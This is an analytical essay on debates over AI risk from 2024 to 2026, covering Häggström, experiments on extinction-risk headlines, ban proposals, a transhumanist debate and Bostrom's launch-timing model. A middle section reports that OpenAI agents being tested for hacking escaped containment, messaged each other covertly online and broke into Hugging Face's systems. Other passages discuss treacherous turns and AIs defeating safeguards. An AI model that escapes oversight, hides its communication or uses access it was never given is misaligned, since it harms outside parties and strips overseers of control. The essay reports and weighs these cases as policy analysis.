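The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the two sides are natural allies. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) uses "AI ethics" for work on problems such as bias, privacy and deepfakes, and "AI safety" for work on machines that could take control from people. Both fields call for caution, which accelerationists want to avoid. Häggström also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote shortly after ChatGPT's release that the leading companies did not know how to control their AIs. Until they do, they cannot reliably prevent racist answers or anything worse.

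Häggström says his sympathies lie mostly with safety. He finds that demands that the other side keep quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethicists, and he suggests that their politics may help explain why they dismiss extinction risk. That suggestion fits poorly with his complaint that Gebru and Torres dig through their opponents' ideological connections.

His argument about attention is better. Warnings about extinction take attention from present harms only if the total amount of attention is more or less fixed. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on the risks of AI, half of them about present harms. If extinction then becomes news and the total rises to 160, with 40% about present harms, those harms get 64 articles, 14 more than before. Both critics and defenders of the warnings could cite these figures, because the share fell while the number rose. With a 40% share, the number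 of articles about present harms would fall only if the total grew by less than a quarter.

Häggström cites two early studies. Grunewald found a substantial net increase in several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics in the months after the warnings of spring 2023, through the end of the year. The release of GPT-4 that March could explain much of this increase. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics.

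The largest test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper style so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

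The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted *p* is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
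| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the idea of distraction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted *p* of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a true fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, and more capable of it.

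This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't settle the dispute over resources, because participants can rate both kinds of harm as serious, but foundations and parliamentary committees have to divide limited money and time. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion just after people read the headlines, while AlgorithmWatch is worried about years of grants, fellowships and access to senators. Testing that would require tracing what funders and legislators gave up when they turned to extinction risk. Until there is such evidence, critics should treat crowding out as a possible effect of the debate rather than an established one.

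### The break-in at Hugging Face

In 2026 AI laboratories disclosed cases in which their agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had entered real computer systems without authorisation. In the best-known case, in July, models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability escaped the test environment and compromised part of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had secretly communicated through message boards, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). One of them wrote, "We are stuck. Perhaps answer online?"

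An experiment at OpenAI damaged Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part, making the incident a clear example of the accountability failures that concern AlgorithmWatch. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for giving outside investigators no access to the internal model largely responsible for starting the attack, and for failing to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compares this to a plane crash in which the manufacturer limits the investigation. Fortune calls for a regulator that can compel companies to cooperate. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also blames governance and warns against inflated claims, though Recorded Future is a security company with an interest in how customers see the threat.

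People who fear superintelligence can cite the same facts as evidence that control failed. OpenAI had built an environment to contain its models, and they got out. The message about being stuck suggests that they went online for help with the test. If so, they broke into a company as a means to an unrelated end, which is consistent with Bostrom's argument about convergent goals. Grba's objection that software would not make domination its ultimate purpose doesn't address this case, because the agents needed no such purpose.

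The case is very different from the treacherous turn, in which an AI hides its plan until it is strong enough to carry it out. An agent that goes online because it is stuck needs no such plan. OpenAI was also testing these models on hacking, which makes it less surprising that they hacked, and Hugging Face caught them. The break-in is strong evidence that one laboratory could not contain its agents, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

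The incident also only partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They wrote that the risks of AI arise mainly when organisations deploy it, and that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone let it near important ones. These agents reached another company's systems during a test, before any customer had decided to trust them, and slow adoption offers no protection against that. Resilience did help, however. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack, and that the company's own AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct it.

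The two readings lead to different decisions about the next model. If the problem was a lack of accountability, OpenAI could hand over complete records, compensate Hugging Face and continue training. If it was a lack of control, laboratories should not make more capable agents until someone understands why these ones attacked. An investigator with legal powers would be useful in either case, which lends some support to Häggström's alliance.

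### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Breaking into a company is a different skill from improving AI, so the July attack is not evidence that AI research can speed itself up, which an intelligence explosion also requires. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI development already relied heavily on AI in 2025, but they expected automation to increase gradually, without a single moment at which machines take over. They note that the yearly number of AI papers had been doubling in less than two years, while the transformer design had dominated the field for most of a decade. More research had not brought new central ideas at the same rate. However, this evidence predates the models of 2026, and progress can be fast without a new central idea.

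AI doing a growing share of the work is also not the same as self-acceleration. Suppose AI did 80% of the research instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old pace. Research would then go five times as fast, but it would stay at that speed. It would keep accelerating only if laboratories kept shrinking the part that waits for people, chips or experiments. So a laboratory's report that AI writes 80% of its code would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun, especially since writing code is only part of research.

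Häggström expects development to become much faster once AIs match people at AI research. If advances of similar size came at steadily shorter intervals, without a matching increase in staff or computing power, that would be a better sign of this than the share of code written by AI. Outsiders can't check for this unless companies keep complete records and have to show them to somebody.

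## The 2025 ban proposals and the Humanity+ debate of January 2026

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to stop anyone in the world from building superintelligence. A month later the Future of Life Institute also called for a prohibition. In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated the danger with three old acquaintances from the Extropians list, none of whom accepted his conclusion.

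### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding of AI, a qualification their title omits. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares discusses why it matters that people "grow" these systems instead of crafting them. Programmers decide what each line of ordinary software does, whereas engineers who train a language model choose a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well. Nobody writes goals into those numbers or can yet reliably tell from them what goals a model has.

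The two men then argue that good behaviour in training doesn't show what a system will pursue later. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but produced people who like sex and sweet food, and who invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. An AI could likewise pick up drives that earned high scores in training but lead to very strange behaviour once it has more options.

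From there the book follows, with less hedging, Bostrom's argument about a superintelligence that takes the resources people need. Nobody would be left to learn from a failure, so the first attempt has to work. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to make it work.

Currier (2025) quotes a New York Times profile in which Yudkowsky puts the chance that AI will kill the reporter at 99.5%. If the argument needs five things to be true, each has to be about 99.9% likely, given the others, to produce that figure. Yudkowsky would probably object to counting this way, because he thinks many different routes lead to the same end. Still, the step from "we can't predict its goals" to "its goals will leave no room for us" looks much less than 99.9% likely. Goertzel objected years ago that engineers don't draw minds at random, and language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In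 January Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection by saying that making "a little baby AI say the right things today" doesn't show whose side it will be on when it is vastly smarter. That is a good reason to be unsure, but it doesn't justify 99.5% confidence in disaster.

Critics also brought up the record of such predictions. A Guardian review quoted by Currier notes that the book lists dangers people played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The reviewer responds with predicted catastrophes that never came, from Malthus's population collapse to the Y2K computer bug. Neither list shows how often warnings are right. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* recalls that Yudkowsky once expected his own institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". This is a reason to distrust his dates, but it has less bearing on what a superintelligence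 would do if somebody built one.

### Two conditions for lifting a prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence came out on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It is one sentence long. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until two conditions hold:

- there is broad scientific consensus that the development will be safe and controllable;
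- there is strong public buy-in.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a much odder alliance than the one behind the 2023 letters. It included the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates.

The signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only requires adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions fit, because the prohibition could be lifted. Whether it amounts to a safety standard or a permanent ban depends on whether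 one thinks scientists will ever solve the safety problem.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected to the statement's condition for lifting the ban. He said he would have kept quiet if it had simply said never to build superintelligence, but he could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted "until proven safe". He also thought that only a global body with essentially unchecked power could enforce such a rule. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anybody had defined "child" or "labour", and Ball answered that child labour is far easier to police. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who signed the statement, reports the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

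Ball has identified a real difficulty. Scientists could reach a consensus by studying weaker systems, but if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence about stronger ones. The consensus would then have to come from theory or from a way of reading a system's goals directly, which might take decades. This difficulty doesn't justify going ahead without the evidence. Mowshowitz also points out that many of the statement's loudest opponents think superintelligence is a long way off. If they are right, a prohibition would stop very little for years.

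The public buy-in condition is the more techno-progressive of the two. Even a superintelligence that every expert considered safe would stay illegal if people did not want it, which comes close to what AlgorithmWatch had asked for a month earlier. The condition also reverses the burden of proof in More's proactionary principle. But the statement doesn't say how to measure buy-in. The institute published a US poll in which 64% said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and 5% supported unregulated development. Tegmark described this result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently by subtracting 5 from 100, which would count anyone who was unsure as an opponent. A parliamentary vote would be a better test of buy-in than either number.

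The fullest transhumanist reply came three days later from Giulio Prisco. His Mindplex article *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argues that too much money and military interest is at stake for a petition to stop the research, and that a Western ban would move the work to China, rogue states and criminals. This is a strong objection to a ban limited to the West, which the statement doesn't ask for, but most of it wouldn't apply to a treaty that China had signed. Prisco would oppose even a ban that worked, because he believes humanity has a cosmic duty to give birth to superintelligent "mind children."

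### Four old acquaintances on Zoom

Humanity+ held its discussion online on 9 January 2026, without a moderator. Yudkowsky debated Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who had worked at Bostrom's Oxford institute. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to a conversation that was not meant to reach a consensus.

Two published accounts describe the recording. Prisco, who wrote Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". The unsigned summary by Stellar Moments gives more detail about who answered whom. The accounts agree on the four main positions, so Prisco's loyalties don't seem to have distorted those. However, he leaves out some of Yudkowsky's best replies and reports several objections without saying who made them. In a minor discrepancy, Prisco associates the opening remarks on machine consciousness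 with Ray Kurzweil, while the summary credits them to the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss.

Yudkowsky's argument concerned black boxes, systems whose makers can't explain their behavior. When More asked whether the danger came from present language models or from any superintelligence, Yudkowsky said that any black-box method would end in much the same way, and that developers would have to switch to a transparent design to have even a chance of a good outcome. He had once hoped for such a design, which he called "Friendly AI", but he now doubts that even this would be enough because he has seen how carelessly people handle the technology. He also doesn't expect much from research into reading a model's internal workings, which he compares to trying to outwit an alien whose mind you can read but who is smarter than you and keeps getting smarter.

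Prisco replies in his review that people are black boxes too. We can't inspect our neighbours' minds, yet we live with them. That's true, but no neighbour can overpower everyone else at once, and people are safe to live with mostly because others can stop them.

More asked why many AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, would all turn against humans. He suggested that some might settle for a good enough result instead of pursuing their goals to the limit. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to humans, would look the same to humans as an AI with one. Bill Gates wants many things, he said, and still won't give you a billion dollars. This refutes the idea that complicated goals are automatically kind. It also refutes Vita-More's complaint, on the website of her Human+ AI Project, that the paperclip story assumes rigid goals. But it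 doesn't answer More's point that there would be many different AIs. Laws and other people keep Gates from taking your house, and More doesn't explain in either account what would restrain AIs in the same way.

### Dying of old age instead

More's main claim, which he had also made in 2023, was that delay kills too, because everybody is already dying of ageing. Neither account records a direct reply from Yudkowsky, but an answer follows from his remark that the four differed over predictions, not values. If his predictions are right, AGI would kill people before it could cure them, and the lives More wants to save would be lost either way. Bostrom weighed the two kinds of death against each other in a paper published the same year as the debate.

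David Wood gave a different answer in February, in a blog post called "Removing the pressure to rush". Wood thinks fear of ageing makes people more willing to gamble on superintelligence. They hear that about 100,000 people die of ageing every day and conclude that the risk is worth taking. He would remove this pressure by making progress against ageing with the AI and biotechnology that already exist.

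Wood proposes an experiment on mice. Ordinary laboratory mice live about 30 months, and researchers would start treating them at 18 months with eight therapies that repair different kinds of cell damage. The aim is to extend their remaining life from about 12 months to at least 24. An earlier trial combined four therapies, and their effects added up but did not double remaining life. Wood runs the foundation that is raising money for this work. He admits that profit and rivalry between countries also drive the race to superintelligence, and success in mice would not yet give people a treatment. But if ordinary biology started to show results, More's argument would be much weaker, because waiting for a safer superintelligence would no longer mean accepting death from ageing.

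### Sandberg's layers and Vita-More's missing agreement

Sandberg thinks the risks are real and that safety will have to be approximate. He favours the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safeguard has holes but a disaster gets through only if the holes line up. Yudkowsky replied that the book's title is not "it might maybe possibly kill you", which restates his view without defending it. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail and said the practical issue was whether people could add enough of them.

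A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement between Sandberg and Yudkowsky. If each of five safeguards fails one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, all five fail together once in 100,000 attempts. A system that made a thousand dangerous attempts a year would have about a 1% chance of getting through each year, and a sixth safeguard would cut that to about 0.1%. But if there is a 1% chance that the AI understands all the safeguards well enough to defeat them together, adding more can't reduce the risk below 1%. Sandberg's model works well against accidents and against opponents who are not much cleverer than the people who built the safeguards, while Yudkowsky is worried about an opponent that looks for a way through all of them at once.

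Sandberg also tried to use the comparison with evolution as a reason for hope. He said that natural selection "totally lost control" of humans, and that the result was far richer than anything it was selecting for. AI might surprise its makers in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that nature is wonderful but also "pretty horrifying". He could have added that humans are in the position of natural selection in this comparison, so the good outcome would be for whatever replaces us.

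Vita-More objected to the idea of alignment itself. "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades," she told the other three. "We're not aligned." She argued that if four friends can't agree, it makes little sense to demand that machines share humanity's values. She proposed a "bilateral alignment" in which people would also take some account of the machines' preferences, because every working relationship needs some flexibility.

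Neither account reports a reply, but "aligned" can mean either agreeing fully or just not wanting each other dead. The four friends disagree about a great deal but are aligned in the second sense, which is closer to what Yudkowsky is asking for. They are also roughly equal in power, so each has reasons to compromise that a superintelligence might not have. Vita-More's point is much stronger against anyone who hopes to give a machine one correct set of human values, since no such set seems to exist.

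### Bombing the data centres

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built AI despite an agreement not to. He imagined a case in which the United States and China agree that nobody will build it, North Korea goes ahead anyway, and the two powers destroy its data centres with conventional bombs because they fear AI more than nuclear weapons. According to Mindplex, he would count humanity's survival as a success even if it required a conventional war.

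Sandberg took the treaty seriously because dull bureaucratic agreements often have great force. But he objected that violations would be hard to detect. Enriching uranium takes huge plants, while AI needs less hardware every year, which would make secret facilities harder for a government to find and bomb. Max More objected that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and that such a regime would be an existential threat to freedom. Bostrom's definition of existential risk supports the second claim.

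Another problem with Yudkowsky's example is that North Korea has nuclear weapons, so an attack that began with conventional bombs might not stay conventional. He could reply that a credible threat would rarely have to be carried out. But the threat works only against countries weaker than the two enforcers, because if the United States or China broke the agreement, the other could hardly bomb it.

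Mark S. Miller, a software researcher and senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, thinks a ban could backfire. According to a description of his four-hour discussion with Yudkowsky, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Miller argues that a pause would make a single dominant superintelligence more likely. For example, honest developers might stop while a secret project continues, leaving nobody else with a system strong enough to resist it. How likely this is depends on how good the inspections are.

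Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI have worked on inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until AI development can continue without risks such as extinction. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. He acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from the dangerous kind. More's fear of authoritarian control seems most justified for the restriction on research, because inspectors can count chips in a building but would have to watch people to find out what they are working on.

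### Wood's seven points

Wood had published a gentler plan before either the book or the statement. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, on his blog dw2 (2024), he considers four policies. Governments could urge every developer to be careful, let only one organisation in the world build superintelligence, pause the specific steps that lead to it, or pause all improvements to AI. He would begin by pausing the specific steps. He argues that appeals for care will fail because somebody will cut corners, that a single careful organisation could still lose control, and that pausing all improvements would remove the benefits that might persuade countries to sign.

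His agreement rests on seven points that enough powerful governments, including those of the United States and China, would have to accept:

1. Restraint is in each country's own interest, because there is no point in winning a "suicide race".
2. "Passive" AIs, kept below the level of superintelligence, can deliver the main economic and humanitarian benefits.
3. Good ideas for preventing dangerous AI already exist, such as controls on very large computing resources.
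4. So do good ideas for monitoring and auditing, which would also cover groups that have not signed.
5. National leaders can remain masters in their own countries as long as they apply the safety rules.
6. The rules can change as people learn more.
7. The rules are unfinished, but people could complete them quickly with enough resources.

Wood considers the first two points the most important because he thinks nobody would feel any urgency without the first and governments would soon backslide without the second. He would also guarantee a share of the benefits to countries that give up their own AI ambitions. Even if More accepted much of the first point, he could still reject the agreement because of the second, since he wants AGI to solve problems that he thinks narrower tools won't solve in time.

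The fourth and fifth points conflict. Inspectors who can enter any data centre limit a government's authority at home, and Wood also wants the signatories to stop other countries from breaching the terms. He mentions sanctions and "other policies" but not bombing, and he would still have to explain what happens when sanctions fail.

Wood recommends the restrictions in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI. It would prohibit AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed and AIs that can break out of their environment. The second ban would have covered the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would need licences for training, computing power and applications. Wood expects to revise the agreement later. If researchers learn to predict what a new system will be able to do, one global body might build superintelligence under supervision. If they fail, governments might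 have to pause all new AI.

A pause gets harder to maintain as hardware improves. Wood hopes that narrow AI will help monitoring improve at least as fast as hardware. Sandberg expects the opposite, and neither has much evidence. Wood did not think Donald Trump's return to the presidency changed the fundamentals. A year later, in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (dw2, 2025), he added the techno-progressive worry that the few people who control systems just short of AGI may be as dangerous as a misaligned superintelligence. That worry also applies to his own supervised global body.

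### Merging, and Istvan's change of position

Vita-More and others in the January discussion preferred to enhance people so that they could keep up with AI. Yudkowsky was sceptical of merging with machines but had "some hope" for making humans more intelligent. He said that many humans start out friendly and that, unlike with an AI, you can check whether they are still friendly after an enhancement. When Sandberg suggested running detailed copies of human brains on computers, Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" copies who would modify one of their number, observe the result and proceed step by step. This is more careful than training a black box, but it lets a tiny, self-selected group decide everyone's future, which Goertzel called vanguardism in 2015.

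Sam Altman is an earlier and more powerful advocate of merging. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes his 2017 blog post "The Merge", where he guesses that humans will either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or work out how to merge with it. The essay objects that if everyone becomes a digital mind, our species has died out anyway, so Altman's good outcome is also an extinction. Steve Fuller would disagree, because he doesn't tie being human to having a human body. I think that in ordinary morality, choice matters more than either definition allows. A person who uploads willingly has lost much less than one who is killed. But Altman also expects any future without a merge to end in conflict, which leaves little choice for people who want to stay as they are.

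Zoltan Istvan, the founder of the Transhumanist Party, now distinguishes enhancing people from building superintelligence. He was a libertarian until 2018, and by early 2026 he was running for governor of California as a Democrat and proposing a universal basic income as his answer to lost jobs. In *Zoltan Istvan, escritor y fundador del Partido Transhumanista* (2026), an interview with Diario Financiero during a Chilean science conference, he says that creating a superintelligence wouldn't count as transhumanism for him unless he were part of it. He says that ideally people would connect their brains to one, but that the more we develop AI, the more we realise it probably isn't safe. He now expects implants to run on a simple chip with no link to an outside AI.

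Istvan still wants AI to develop medicines, and he thinks people will probably stop ageing within ten years. The AI he wants resembles Wood's passive AIs, and many transhumanists could use his test of whether a machine improves anybody's life or only its own abilities. Goertzel rejects this separation and wants AGI built. He answered Yudkowsky and Soares with an essay that the podcaster Liron Shapira lists as "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". Istvan's condition also does little to address safety, because a superintelligence that he had joined could be just as dangerous to everyone who had not.

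### From prohibition to pacing

In the summer of 2026 several proposals called for delay instead of a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published a grim forecast in 2025, wanted to put off superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence for good but can slow it down until the world is ready. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared that month, and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators.

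On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A year earlier, according to Transformer, White House AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering", so the government's tone had changed considerably. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not require scientific consensus or public consent before a company builds superintelligence. It is closer to what More could accept than to anything Wood or Yudkowsky asked for.

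A delay until 2040 would be much harder for More to accept. At Wood's figure of 100,000 deaths a day, about 365 million people would die in ten years. AI would save all of them only if it arrived ten years sooner, was safe, and cured ageing immediately. Other transhumanists were more interested in how to build the AI than in when. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project announced a further discussion with Goertzel, More and Voss on designs such as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI is initially unsure what people want and learns it by working with them.

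Later that autumn, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. He asked the industry to leave its default path and to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

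## Bostrom's 2026 argument for accepting risk to save existing lives

Max More's complaint that delay also kills had few numbers behind it until Nick Bostrom supplied some in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, given that it might kill them all and that they will die anyway without it. Under many of his assumptions the answer is "soon", even at levels of risk that would horrify most people. Readers who knew him for his warnings about extinction had reason to be surprised. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the paper's abstract in February (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

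### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. He rejects some writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play goes home in good health. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death every day, which accumulates over time. Surgery could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the odds, how good life would be afterwards, and whether a better surgeon might soon be available.

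Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 people already die every day. But they die one at a time and leave children and institutions behind, whereas a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors.

Bostrom deliberately takes the person-affecting view in the paper, so only people alive now count. On the impersonal view, extinction is far worse because it also prevents every later generation from existing. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and digital minds with moral status. Leaving out digital minds is a large omission for a transhumanist, since many in the movement hope to become them.

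### When launching lengthens life

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives people an average of 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person who faced that risk indefinitely would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

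(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a 97% risk, people would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years, for an average of 42 more years, compared with 40 if superintelligence were not launched. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life. Launching now is better than never launching when

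*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises from 97% to 98.6% in the first case and from 33% to 67% in the second.

Bostrom says that his conclusion holds even on highly pessimistic assumptions, but it doesn't hold on Yudkowsky's. A 99.5% chance of death leaves a life expectancy of seven years, so by Bostrom's reasoning Yudkowsky should refuse the launch unless life afterwards would be about six times as good as life now. The argument is stronger against someone who thinks the risk is 10% and would forbid superintelligence forever.

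### How long to wait

People could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer, but some people now alive would die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls exponentially at rate *k*, so after *t* years it is *P* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*).

A short extra wait raises the chance of surviving the launch at a rate of *kP*. It costs *m*₀(1 − *P*), because people die at rate *m*₀ and each of them had a 1 − *P* chance of a very long life. People also get to live through the wait, which on the same scale is worth *m*₁. The gains and the loss balance when

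*kP* + *m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*), or *P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀)

People should therefore wait while the risk is above this level and launch when it falls to it.

With *k* = 0.2, *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the formula gives a launch risk of 0.0243/0.225, or 10.8%. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to that level after ln(0.5/0.108)/0.2 ≈ 7.7 years. In the first year, waiting removes about nine percentage points of risk, and deaths before the launch offset little more than one of them. By the end of the wait, the two effects are equal. Launching at once would give people an average of 700 more years, while waiting would give them about 1,040, even though 17% of them would die before the launch.

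Bostrom derives the same rule in an appendix but expresses progress as the share of the risk removed each year. A cut of 20% a year corresponds to *k* = −ln(0.8) = 0.223, which makes the wait 7.3 years. His table of waits has no row for 20%. For a starting risk of 50%, it lists 9.4 years at 10% annual progress and 3.9 years at 50%, and the formula reproduces both. The formula does not reproduce the 14.3 years listed for a 95% risk and 1% annual progress, where the correct figure is about 31.4 years. A reader who recoded the model pointed out the discrepancy in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the rationalist forum LessWrong.

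Very slow and very fast progress in safety both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only a little, and with no progress the rule is again to launch at any risk below 97%. When progress is very fast, a short delay is enough to make the launch much safer. If the initial risk is 50%, the simple model never recommends waiting as long as ten years, whatever the rate of progress.

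The model exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a 2.5% risk of death each year for everyone, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of some eight billion people. Most people are young enough that their risk is low now and will rise later. With a yearly risk of 0.8%, the 7.7-year wait becomes about thirteen years. The true figure would be between the two, because people now alive would age during the wait.

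### Discounting, caution and the worse-off

Bostrom then varies his assumptions about what people value. Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount the future by 3% a year, distant centuries lose most of their value, so people have less reason to accept risk to reach them. The prospect of better lives after the launch of superintelligence makes the risk more worth taking.

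Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this with the utility function *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where *x* is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Multiplying *x* by 35 then multiplies its utility by only about 14.

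The table adds these assumptions one at a time. The limits come from putting Bostrom's values into his formulas, and Bostrom gives the waiting times himself.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait from a 50% risk that falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
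| The same, with extra years worth less | 61% | 8.4 years |

An ordinary discount rate therefore cuts the 97% figure by more than half. It can also make the optimal wait very long. If the risk starts at 80% and falls by 0.1% a year, the optimal wait in the discounted model is 612 years. At the model's death rate, fewer than one in four million of today's people would live to see the launch.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. With a 50% risk and *k* = 0.2, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about two years, and someone with sixty years left nearly ten. People who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom concludes that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, should favour an earlier launch than the average suggests.

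Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life and would gain little from living longer. That view would shift concern towards the young, who have more to lose from an early launch. He thinks old age seems complete mainly because it is so often painful and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live another thousand years.

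### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In all these models, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers could then examine the actual system and use it in their work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then very little progress. A pause is most useful at the beginning of this period, before companies deploy the system widely. The best pause in these models often lasts months or a few years. In some scenarios it is even better to reach AGI sooner, so the rapid safety work can start earlier.

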